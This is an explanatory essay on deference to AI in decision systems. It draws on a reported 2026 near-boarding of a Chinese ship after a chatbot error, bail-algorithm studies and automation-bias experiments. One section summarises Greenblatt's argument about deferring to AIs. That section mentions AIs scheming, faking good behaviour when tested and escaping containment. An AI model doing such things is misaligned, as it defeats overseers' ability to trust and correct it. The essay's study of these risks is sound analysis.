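# Filtered information and deference in AI-assisted decision systems

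## How a report reaches a decision-maker and how errors come back

Military officers, doctors, benefits caseworkers and ministers now make some decisions using AI systems that search records, score cases and draft reports. None of them sees all the facts. The AI system selects and words part of what they read, and the companies and agencies that build and run it choose what to report about its faults. An error can then reach the person who decides, while the information that would expose it never reaches anyone able to fix it.

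A case from the spring of 2026 illustrates most of the steps by which a report reaches a decision-maker and errors come back. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) places the episode in the middle of the US war with Iran.

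Intelligence about the ship's manifest, or cargo list, came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii, and an analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about it. According to CNN's account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) from government holdings and misidentified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

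The report circulated across the military, which planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft were already in the air. Officials examined the report more closely only just before the operation, according to the CNN passage reproduced in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong, and the operation was stopped.

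This account relies on unnamed sources who spoke to CNN. Four of them described the plan to intercept, but only two described the boarding party. A single source said that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", the two phrases that made the headlines, so the estimate of how close the two countries came to fighting is one person's. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had not answered by the time The Straits Times published *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* points out that the ship's name and the exact date are not public either. One source told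 CNN that the episode was not isolated, but gave no count. The case is therefore useful for seeing how the parts connect, but it provides almost no evidence of how often such incidents happen.

### The chain from event to correction

Several steps separate the cargo in the hold from the officials who called off the operation, and information can be lost at each. The table lists these steps, using the ship as an example. Its entries are possibilities, because the public account covers only some of them.

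| Link | What a filter can take away | Who may defer | What can reveal an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event: the ship takes on its cargo | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | An inspection of the hold |
| Record: the manifest and the signals intelligence | Facts that nobody collected or wrote down | Analysts who treat the record as complete | A separate record that conflicts with it |
| AI output: the chatbot's answer about the cargo | Documents the system passed over; doubt about the match | The analyst who asked | The analyst's own reading of the manifest |
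| Report: the AI-drafted intelligence report | The chatbot's part in the finding; other readings of the evidence | Officials who receive it | A reviewer who asks for the sources |
| Decision: the plan to intercept | Objections that staff do not pass upward | Commanders, and those who carry out the order | A refusal to act on the report |
| Outcome: what a boarding party would have found | Results that nobody logs | Anyone who takes silence for success | Cargo that does not match the report |
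| Correction: officials trace the mistake to a chatbot | News of the fault that stays inside one office | Users who assume that someone has fixed the tool | A notice to everyone who relies on the tool |

A *filter* is any step that selects, shortens, rewords or withholds information before it reaches the *decision-maker*, the person or body with authority to act on a report. The word does not imply bad intent. A commander cannot read every intercept, and a good summary is a filter that leaves out the right things. Filtering also happens without AI. CNN attributed the detail about the boarding party to two sources, but Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* attributes it to all four, because somebody shortened a paragraph and doubled the apparent number of sources.

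AI filtered the ship intelligence at two points. The first was the choice of material behind the answer, and the retellings differ on who made that choice. In the Hindustan Times version, the chatbot itself combined the secret and open material, while in The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, the analyst supplied the mixture. The difference matters because an analyst who picked out the documents had at least handled them, whereas a system that retrieves its own material from a database may base an answer on documents no person has read. The second filter was the rewriting. Officials learned of the chatbot's role only when they looked harder, which suggests the finished report either omitted it or mentioned it where a busy reader would miss it.

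Information about the AI system itself is also filtered, in the other direction. The *developer* is the organisation that builds and trains the system, and the *operator* is the one that uses it and reports on how it performs. In the ship case, the operator is some part of the US military and the developer is unknown. Either may learn of a fault and decide how much to report about it.

To call an AI output wrong, someone needs *ground truth*, the correct answer established independently of that output. For the ship, ground truth was what was in the hold. The manifest is close to ground truth but can't replace it, because a smuggler would be unlikely to list weapons parts. Officials who reread the manifest could discover that the report had no basis and still not know what the ship carried. A second intelligence report would have helped even less if its writer had relied on the first, because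 two documents based on the same chatbot answer will agree whether the answer is right or wrong.

### Deference and automation bias

*Deference* means accepting an AI output in place of one's own judgement, with little or no independent check. It seems to have happened more than once in the decisions about the ship. The analyst passed on the chatbot's identification, and the officials who received the report planned an operation based on it. Those officials may not have known that they were deferring to an AI. The report was in the standard format, which Ynet says military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable.

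*Automation bias* takes two forms, which researchers who study cockpits call errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows automated advice although other available evidence shows that it is wrong, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning, despite normal readings in plain view. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the automation failed to flag it, as when a warning light fails to come on and nobody checks the gauge.

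The ship case resembles an error of commission, but the public facts do not quite establish one. Automation bias requires that contrary evidence was available. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* notes that outsiders do not know whether the analyst was aware of the chatbot's mistake. It is also unclear whether the manifest would have revealed the mistake to a careful reader. An analyst who passed on the answer with no means of checking it was careless but did not show automation bias. The case for automation bias rests on experiments because they can control what evidence people have. One such experiment is the Wharton study of "cognitive surrender" that Defense One (2026) describes.

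An error of omission would have left much less trace. Suppose a different ship really did carry weapons parts and the chatbot's answer described them as machine tools. No alarm would go out, no aircraft would take off, and the ship would sail on because officials would have no reason to investigate further. CNN's sources could describe the false alarm because it prompted people to act.

### When deference is justified

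People routinely defer to instruments and are usually right to. A nurse is justified in trusting a thermometer without checking it against her own hand because the thermometer has a record of accuracy. By the same test, deferring to an AI system is justified if, on similar cases checked against ground truth, it has been right more often than the person who would otherwise decide.

Suppose an AI and a person each judge 100 cases with two possible answers. The AI is right 90 times and the person 80 times, and their errors are independent. Both are right in 72 cases and both are wrong in 2. They disagree in the other 26, of which the AI has 18 right and the person has 8. If a decision-maker cannot tell these 26 cases apart and all mistakes are equally bad, it is best to side with the AI each time. This holds even if the errors are not independent, because whoever is right more often overall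 must also be right in most of the disagreements. Yet 8 of the AI's 10 errors are among those disagreements. A person who keeps forming a separate judgement brings those errors to notice, even if the AI's answer is adopted, but would not do so by simply accepting the output.

A system can be highly accurate overall and still be wrong most of the times it flags something. Suppose, hypothetically, that one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons and that a system classifies 99 per cent of ships correctly, whether they carry such parts or not. Among 10,000 ships, it will very probably flag the one carrying parts, but it will also flag about 100 others. The developer could truthfully advertise 99 per cent accuracy, yet a commander who boarded every flagged ship would be wrong about 99 times in 100. Boarding a Chinese vessel by mistake is also much more serious than misfiling a cargo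 list. So even if it makes sense for an analyst to defer to the system when sorting manifests, it may not for a commander deciding whether to launch aircraft.

Nobody outside knows which chatbot the analyst used for the ship report, so outsiders can't look up how well it identifies cargo. The officials seem to have trusted the report's format, presumably because analysts had for years read their sources and written up what they found in that format. AI drafting produced a document that looked the same but was made by a different process. The earlier analysts' track record therefore didn't show that this report was reliable, and a reader might not have been able to tell the difference from the page. Officials also told CNN, according to Ynet, that no single set of rules governs how anyone must verify AI-generated information before it is used in an operational decision.

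Whether deference is justified depends on having grounds to trust the system, not on how one decision turns out. A commander who trusts an untested system has deferred without grounds even if the decision happens to be right, and one who follows a well-tested system has grounds even when it makes a rare mistake. Outcomes help show whether deference is justified only once someone has collected many of them.

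### How errors come back

A *corrective signal* is information that reveals an error to someone able to fix it. It can be an *override* (a person's decision to act against the AI's recommendation), a complaint, an audit finding or a bad outcome that somebody observes. The information must reach someone who can fix the error. An analyst who corrects a chatbot's mistake in his own report without telling anyone protects that one decision, but the next analyst to ask a similar question may get the same wrong answer.

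The signal in the ship case arrived late but in time. The reason officials looked harder at that moment is not public. A final review of the evidence may be routine before a boarding, in which case the checks worked as intended, though with little margin. Or somebody may have had a doubt and acted on it. A routine review would probably catch the next such report too, but officials could not rely on someone having a doubt again. TechRadar notes that no information is available about which verification procedures the report went through before it reached the people preparing the operation.

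If the boarding had gone ahead, sailors would have opened the containers and seen what was in them, which would have revealed any error in the report. But the boarding itself would have had serious consequences. A check earlier in the chain takes little effort, perhaps an hour with the manifest, but someone has to decide to do it before anything looks wrong.

Stopping the operation corrected one decision, but the published accounts do not show whether anyone addressed the source of the error, such as by changing practice at the analyst's command, telling the developer about the fault or warning other users of the tool. The public learned of the episode months later, through anonymous sources. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons have since asked for inspectors general to investigate it along with a reported targeting failure in Iran, and to find out whether other significant failures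 have gone undisclosed. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* reports that the material the senators released does not independently establish either incident.

Some evidence suggests that the return path is weak more generally. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of ten officials, each involved in building a different one of more than 300 military AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, although Pentagon guidance encourages it, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small, and some of the projects were at an early stage, when monitoring plans may not exist yet. But if nobody monitors a deployed system, its mistakes can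 come to light only when one is large enough to notice or a user happens to complain.

People who accept this account of the chain draw different conclusions from it. Some hold that decision-makers should follow the more accurate system, which will often be the AI. Others reply that people who defer no longer check the AI, that deference erases the record of errors, that AI systems themselves distort what decision-makers see, or that operators and developers control what anyone can know about faults. They disagree about whether reviewers catch AI errors, whether a second AI can check the first, whether developers disclose faults fully and in time, whether institutions can keep errors visible at an acceptable cost, and whether anyone would catch the errors before a catastrophe.

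## The view that the more accurate system should be followed

The case for deference is older than modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared two ways of using facts about a person to make a prediction, such as whether a patient will recover. In the clinical method, an expert considers the facts, perhaps talks to colleagues, and makes a judgement. In the statistical method, which psychologists also call mechanical, someone enters the facts into an equation and accepts the result.

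Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgement with mechanical prediction, and found that mechanical prediction was almost always at least as accurate. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the results and found that mechanical predictions were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), a review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, also found statistical methods somewhat more accurate.

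The typical advantage is modest, and in more than half of the studies there was no substantial advantage. But the case for deference doesn't depend on a large advantage, because an equation that is only as accurate as an expert is usually cheaper to run and always gives the same answer to the same facts.

The facts in these comparisons could include human observations, such as an interviewer's ratings. The studies are therefore evidence about whether experts or equations should combine the facts, but weak evidence about whether people or machines should gather them. A chatbot that searches intelligence holdings and interprets what it finds does much more than Meehl's equations did. The studies also compared the expert alone with the equation alone, whereas many institutions now show a person the system's output and let that person make the final decision.

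### Which disagreements to win

In the earlier example of an AI that is right in 90 of 100 cases and a person who is right in 80, with independent errors, the AI is right in 18 of their 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent. Always overriding the AI would cut accuracy from 90 to 80 per cent, because the person would then be deciding alone. Someone who could tell which of the two was right in every disagreement would reach 98 per cent, because both are wrong in only two cases.

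So a person can add up to eight points, but only by recognising when the AI is wrong. Overriding the AI in ten disagreements chosen at random would correct about three errors and introduce about seven, lowering accuracy to roughly 86 per cent. To break even, a reviewer has to be right in half of all overrides. Because the AI is right in 18 of the disagreements and wrong in 8, the reviewer must be 2.25 times as likely to override it when it is wrong as when it is right. A reviewer who corrects half of the 8 errors but overturns a quarter of the 18 correct answers ends up at 89.5 per cent, slightly below the AI alone. If the AI improves to 95 per cent while the person stays at 80, the required ratio rises to 4.75.

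### Judges who override a risk score

Bail courts offer unusually good data on whether real decision-makers meet this standard. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 12 per cent of cases where it recommended release and 54 per cent of cases where it recommended detention.

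A judge may override the score only because she is more lenient than the people who set the cut-off. To separate leniency from skill, the economists compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed if the court had instead released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who followed the algorithm's ranking and changed only the cut-off would do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

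The other difficulty is that nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases almost at random among judges on the same shift, so those judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The economists could extrapolate from those judges' results to estimate the misconduct rate if the court released everyone below that score.

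Angelova and colleagues reported in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 that, at equal release rates, the judges' decisions led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. An earlier study of New York bail decisions had suggested that an algorithm could outperform judges working alone, but here the algorithm outperformed most judges even though they had its advice.

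Better and worse judges used the information behind the score in much the same way but differed in how they used everything else. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted to vivid cases. After hearing that a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came next. A chart in the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows a drop of about 12 percentage points.

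Letting only the better judges override the score would be difficult, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them reliably, even with more than three years of data. The better judges were also similar to the others in demographics, politics and experience, though fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to concentrate on the relevant factors that the score omits, rather than automating the decision fully. Their method depends on the law giving these judges a single, measurable aim, so it would not transfer easily to sentencing, where judges may pursue several aims at once.

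### Dividing cases between people and AI

Following the more accurate system can mean following an AI in some cases and a person in others. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) developed a way to work out which cases each should decide.

Suppose the task is to judge whether statements are true, and the AI gives each one a probability *x* of being true. The method requires these probabilities to be calibrated, so that 80 per cent of the statements scored 0.8 are true. Anyone who follows the AI will then be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. *V(x)* is the probability that a person is right after seeing the score *x* and doing whatever research they choose. The designer should automate the decision where *V(x)* is lower than the accuracy of following the AI, and leave it to a person where *V(x)* is higher. A perfectly rational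 person would never be less accurate than the AI, since they could always copy its answer.

To estimate *V(x)*, the designer shows people the AI's score on many cases with known answers, records how often they are right at each score, and fits a smooth curve. This method doesn't require a theory of why people err, but it assumes that their accuracy depends only on the probability the AI conveys, not on its wording or on which other cases the designer has automated.

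In July 2024 the economists ran this experiment with 1,501 people in the United States, who each judged 30 statements drawn from a database built on Wikipedia. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. They did worse than the AI when its score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and better in between. At a score of 0.5, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62 per cent of the time.

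The resulting rule is to automate confident cases and delegate uncertain ones. In September 2024, the economists tested it against several alternatives on new participants.

| Who decides | What the person sees from the AI | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A person, in every case | No score for the statement | 68.9% |
| A person, in every case | The exact score | 72.3% |
| A person, in every case | One of three levels | 72.5% |
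| The AI, in every case | Not applicable | 73.3% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise a person | No score for the statement | 74.7% |
| The AI if confident, otherwise a person | The exact score | 74.9% |

AI assistance clearly helped people who had to decide every case, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Results were better than under either arrangement when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest. Showing people the AI's score on their cases added only 0.2 points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. People did contribute something the AI lacked, but almost all of it came from their own judgment of the uncertain cases.

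Participants spent about 40 per cent less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was undecided. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this reduced effort lowered accuracy only slightly. Overconfidence was the larger problem, and 29 per cent of the statements that participants called definitely false were true. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own research would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, compared with 0.1 points for correcting their distrust of the AI. Professional radiologists in an earlier study showed the opposite pattern, so these findings may not apply to experts.

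People without the AI's scores did about 1.6 points better than predicted from the first experiment, probably because statements that are easy for the AI are also somewhat easier for people. If so, people and AI tend to fail on the same cases, and the 98 per cent ceiling in the earlier example is too high.

The August 2026 version adds a calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model of mid-2026, with web search. Alone, Sol classified 86.4 per cent of statements correctly. The best division of cases between Sol and people is predicted to reach 86.7 per cent accuracy, with people deciding 13.9 per cent of cases, down from 45.5 per cent with GPT-4o. Showing people Sol's score and letting them make the final decision on every statement is predicted to lower accuracy to 83 per cent. This strongly supports deference, but nobody tested new participants. The predictions assume that people would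 respond to Sol's scores as the 2024 participants responded to GPT-4o's. The answer key is also imperfect. When the economists checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors by hand, they found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

### Acceptance by default

Philosophers have a similar debate about experts. According to the track-record argument, a patient whose doctor is right more often than he is should replace his own opinion with hers, because mixing the two risks making him less accurate. In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) rejects the pure form of this argument as applied to AI. An opaque system with a good record may look infallible, so users may assume it already accounts for whatever they know. A doctor who drops her own reasoning in favour of an unexplained output also no longer has reasons of her own to work from.

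Lange would have users treat the output as one weighty reason among others. In practice, this becomes a rule of acceptance by default. A user defers to a system of demonstrated superior reliability, and withholds or reconsiders that deference in four situations:

- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been shown to work;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
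- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

Under this rule, the person who is right 80 per cent of the time can't override the system that is right 90 per cent of the time merely because they disagree. They are not comparably reliable, so they would need one of the other grounds. A bail judge who learns something relevant that the score omits would have the fourth ground. But most of the judges had information that the algorithm lacked, and their overrides still made decisions worse. Evidence has to be predictive as well as new, and Lange's rule doesn't include a test for whether it is predictive.

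Lange thinks few current AI systems would easily qualify for acceptance by default. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, ongoing reliability checks, and a way for users to notice reasons for doubt. He thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close. The chatbot in the ship case would qualify only if someone had validated it for identifying cargo.

### Deferring on AI safety and strategy

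So far the decision-maker has been free to refuse the AI's help. In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Redwood Research, February 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that refusal may become hard to sustain, because organisations that avoid deferring to AI systems will find it harder to compete as those systems become more capable. He also expects that beyond some level of capability, developers could no longer contain a system that was working against them.

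The deference Greenblatt describes goes far beyond accepting a diagnosis. AIs would do nearly all the work of building their successors and making them safe, deal with outside threats such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. He sets demanding conditions for this. The AIs must not scheme, meaning secretly work against the people they serve. They must faithfully pursue those people's interests even on open-ended work that nobody can check, and have the judgement to do it well, ideally as well as the best human experts. They must also accept correction and shutdown, and keep doing so through the equivalent of decades of human work.

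Developers would rely heavily on tests of the AIs' behaviour, so those tests must be trustworthy. The results would be misleading if an AI faked good behaviour, acted differently because it recognised a test, or had been trained on data that an outsider had tampered with. Greenblatt would also hand the task to AIs only slightly more capable than it requires, because weaker systems are less likely to scheme and easier to oversee. He expects even these AIs to work many times faster than people.

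If the first AIs were good enough, though not perfect, they would improve their own reliability and that of their successors. He calls this self-correcting condition a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach. Given a good start and a lead of around a month over the risks, he thinks the chance that the AIs would manage them is perhaps more than 90 per cent. The hard part is getting that start, and he would much prefer more time, writing that deferring in a rush "poses huge risks".

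Greenblatt's argument differs from Meehl's because there are no past cases on which to compare people and AIs at managing the arrival of powerful AI. Greenblatt would defer to AIs when his best guess was that doing so was better than the alternatives. He accepts that if time were running out, he might defer while the danger was still extreme.

### Accuracy has to be known first

Advice to follow the more accurate system is useless to a decision-maker who doesn't know which one that is. In the worked example, the accuracy rates are given as 90 and 80 per cent. In real decisions, a developer's accuracy figure may come from easier cases or from an earlier version of the system.

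People who favour deference reply that accuracy can be measured, and that human judgement should be measured too. A court that has never measured its judges' accuracy has no better grounds for trusting them than for trusting an unmeasured score. To compare the two, an institution can use an *audit sample*, which is a set of cases drawn at random and checked against ground truth whatever the AI said about them. If the AI and the staff judged 400 such cases separately, with the accuracies in the example, the ten-point gap would have a margin of error of about five points, which is small enough to show that the AI was more accurate. A designer can also use this kind of data to recalibrate a system as the mix of cases slowly changes.

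The reply works well for fact-checking, where cases are plentiful and someone can establish the answers. It also works for bail, though researchers needed tens of thousands of cases and near-random assignment to estimate the outcomes that nobody saw. It is much weaker when important errors are rare. If one ship in 10,000 carries parts for nuclear weapons, a random sample of 400 ships has about a 4 per cent chance of including one, and would reveal almost nothing about how often the system misses them. For the work Greenblatt has in mind, the tests would have to show that AIs behave well on tasks that people could not have checked, and at a scale that developers cannot afford to try even once. He expects such tests to help developers improve their systems, but not to provide high assurance.

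## The view that people who defer are no longer a check

Institutions that adopt an accurate AI system usually keep a person to review its output, partly because no test before deployment can rule out every error. Many specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, doubt that this person will catch the remaining errors. They can accept that the system is more accurate than the reviewer, but they argue that noticing its mistakes takes practice and attention, both of which people lose when they defer.

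### The work that automation leaves over

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the classic version of this argument about industrial plants and flight decks. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the tasks they can't automate to people. In practice, those tasks are watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making workers log the readings helps little, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

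Taking over is also hard because skills fade without use. A veteran who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, and has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. Workers who ran a plant by hand would sometimes arrive up to half an hour early to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who steps in during an emergency has no time for that. Bainbridge also worried that the first workers to monitor automated systems relied on skills they had learned from manual work, which their successors would never acquire. Clinical researchers have since tried to measure this loss of skill among doctors.

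Bainbridge's most direct challenge to AI oversight is that engineers install a computer because it decides better than a person, and then ask a person to judge whether it has decided correctly. The person cannot repeat the computation in time, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. She called this "an impossible task", which is too strong where checking an answer is easier than finding it. For example, an analyst who could never search all the government's intelligence holdings can still check a chatbot's answer against a ship's manifest. But this checks only what the chatbot presented, and the analyst would still need to search the holdings to discover what it had left out.

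### Students and pilots in the simulator

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether an automated aid makes people less watchful. Skitka describes the experiment in *Automation*, her final report to NASA, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) treated the findings as a warning about cockpit design. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, which took constant attention. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but the other instruments were always accurate.

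The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students flying without it noticed about 97 per cent of those six, while students who had it noticed about 59 per cent. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it about four times out of six. All but one student followed at least one of these instructions. The students thought the aid was fallible. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent.

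Someone who favours following the more accurate system can also cite this experiment, because students with the aid responded correctly to 88.7 events out of 100 and students without it to 83.7. The whole gain came from the 88 events that the aid handled properly. On the 12 where it failed, students with the aid were right about 5.6 times and students without it about 11.8 times, so the students who used the aid were a poor check on it. If those rates held, the aid would no longer improve overall accuracy once it failed on roughly one event in five, although students would probably trust such an unreliable aid less.

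In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated scenarios. Formally holding pilots accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may be the kind who feel accountable. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected confirming signs that had never appeared. A reviewer's sincere statement that everything checked out is therefore weak evidence that it did.

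In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed such results to how people allocate attention. When several tasks compete, people shift attention from the automated task to the others. This is sensible up to a point, since a reliable aid needs less watching than an unreliable one, but it leaves too little attention on the automated task when the aid fails. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and novices are susceptible, and that practice and instructions do not remove the problem. Skitka's results fit this account only partly. Students with the aid may have moved attention away from the gauges, but they kept the joystick on target no better than the others.

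### Rare errors and wasted checks

Checking can also come to seem pointless when the AI is rarely wrong, even though a missed error may be serious. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds an error if there is one. If the AI is wrong in one case in ten, the reviewer finds an error every 100 minutes on average, but at one case in 1,000, this rises to about 167 hours, or roughly a month of full-time work. Almost every check in that month confirms that the AI was right, and a manager who counts finished cases sees only that the reviewer is slow.

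Dell'Acqua's undated working paper *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* turns this into a simple model. A recruiter can follow the AI's advice without effort, or spend an amount of effort *C* to investigate and be certain of the right answer. If a right answer is worth 1, investigating is worthwhile only when the AI's chance of being wrong is greater than *C*. If *C* is 0.1 and the AI has a 12 per cent chance of being wrong about each candidate, the recruiter always investigates and is always right. With a better AI that has an 8 per cent chance of being wrong, the recruiter never investigates and makes 8 mistakes in 100. The better AI leads to worse decisions only because investigation is so effective in this example. A recruiter who was right only 80 per cent of the time after investigating would do better to follow either AI.

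Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested numeracy, so he could check the recruiters' judgments against test results. Recruiters knew how accurate their assigned AI was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted. The table gives his estimates for those 32 applications, excluding 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

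| AI's own accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Time per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Not applicable | 20 seconds | 72% |
| About 75% | 53% | 30 seconds | 75% |
| About 85% | 74% | 19 seconds | 74% |
| 100% | 85% | 19 seconds | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker of the two imperfect AIs spent about 50% longer on each application and did at least as well as those with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may get better decisions from a worse AI, but the evidence for this is thin. The one-point difference in accuracy between the groups could easily be chance. Their difference on a ten-point score that also counted recruiters' confidence was borderline significant. The groups did not differ significantly in his other measure of effort, the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application.

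"Falling asleep" is also an odd description of the recruiters whose AI was 85 per cent accurate. They spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, and rejected the AI's advice in about a quarter of cases. They were about 11 percentage points less accurate than the AI, so they would have done better to accept every recommendation. Even recruiters with a perfect AI overrode it 15 per cent of the time, wrongly in every case. The experiment is decent evidence that people work harder when they know their AI is weak, but poor evidence that deference made their decisions worse.

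### Seeing the answer first

A reviewer who works hard can still fail as a check if the AI's answer shapes how she reads the case. People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. For example, a benefits caseworker might read an AI system's report that a claimant hid some income. She then opens the file looking for the income, and an unexplained bank transfer looks like confirmation. If she hadn't seen the report, she might have taken the same transfer for a loan from a relative.

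Anchoring reduces the number of errors that disagreement reveals. In the earlier example of 100 cases, the person disagreed with the AI on 8 of its 10 errors. If seeing the AI's answer first leads the person to drop half of all their disagreements at random, the remaining ones reveal only 4 errors. The person has still read every file, and the institution still records 100 reviews.

The order of events may also matter over longer periods. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his own research on different forms of AI assistance. Systems that gave people direct answers, rather than helping them deliberate, were associated with growing reliance. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to spot even obvious errors. People do not always anchor on the AI's output, however. In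 the 2024 experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, fact-checkers saw the AI's score and mostly erred by trusting their own research too much.

### The price of disagreeing

Sometimes a reviewer believes that the AI is wrong and follows it anyway. A judge who releases a defendant against the AI's recommendation will be blamed if he offends, but she can share the blame if the AI recommended release. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, treat this as a penalty that the decision-maker incurs only for a mistake made against the recommendation.

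Let *a* be the harm of detaining someone who would have behaved well, and *b* the harm of releasing someone who goes on to offend or miss court. A judge who cares only about these harms should release a defendant if the probability of misconduct is no more than *a*/(*a* + *b*). If the judge also faces a personal penalty *d* for misconduct after a release that the algorithm advised against, this limit falls to *a*/(*a* + *b* + *d*) when the algorithm recommends detention.

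With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, the limit is 20 per cent. A penalty of 5 lowers it to 10 per cent. The judge will then detain a defendant whom she gives a 15 per cent chance of misconduct, although by her own estimate releasing him would do less harm. That estimate already includes whatever she learned from the recommendation, so the penalty only makes her more cautious to protect herself. It also hides what she knows, because even if something she learned in the courtroom persuaded her that the defendant was safe, her decision looks the same as if she had agreed with the algorithm.

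McLaughlin and Spiess conclude that if people are reluctant to override a recommendation to detain, the algorithm should make that recommendation less often, even in some cases where it would otherwise be the better advice. The algorithm can also return "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, or withhold its risk score in borderline cases. Withholding a score loses information, but it lets the judge act on what she knows without going against the algorithm. The loss may be small, since in the fact-checking experiment, showing people the score in cases where the AI was uncertain made almost no difference to accuracy.

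The penalty is an assumption of the model, and its size will vary between workplaces. The bail judges studied by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so any penalty they felt did not stop them disagreeing. An official whose supervisor audits every override may feel a much larger penalty.

### Agents that ask for approval

The experiments so far gave people one answer at a time to judge. AI agents carry out many steps on their own, such as searching files, running programs and sending messages. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that supervising agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and contains no new experiment.

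The most obvious difficulty is that an agent produces material faster than anyone can read it. To follow its work, a person would have to read its plans, its written reasoning, its instructions to the tools it used and its exchanges with other software. Even a simple question, such as why the agent chose one tool over another, may be impossible to answer in practice. The person is usually also the user, who wants the task finished and now has to monitor the agent as well.

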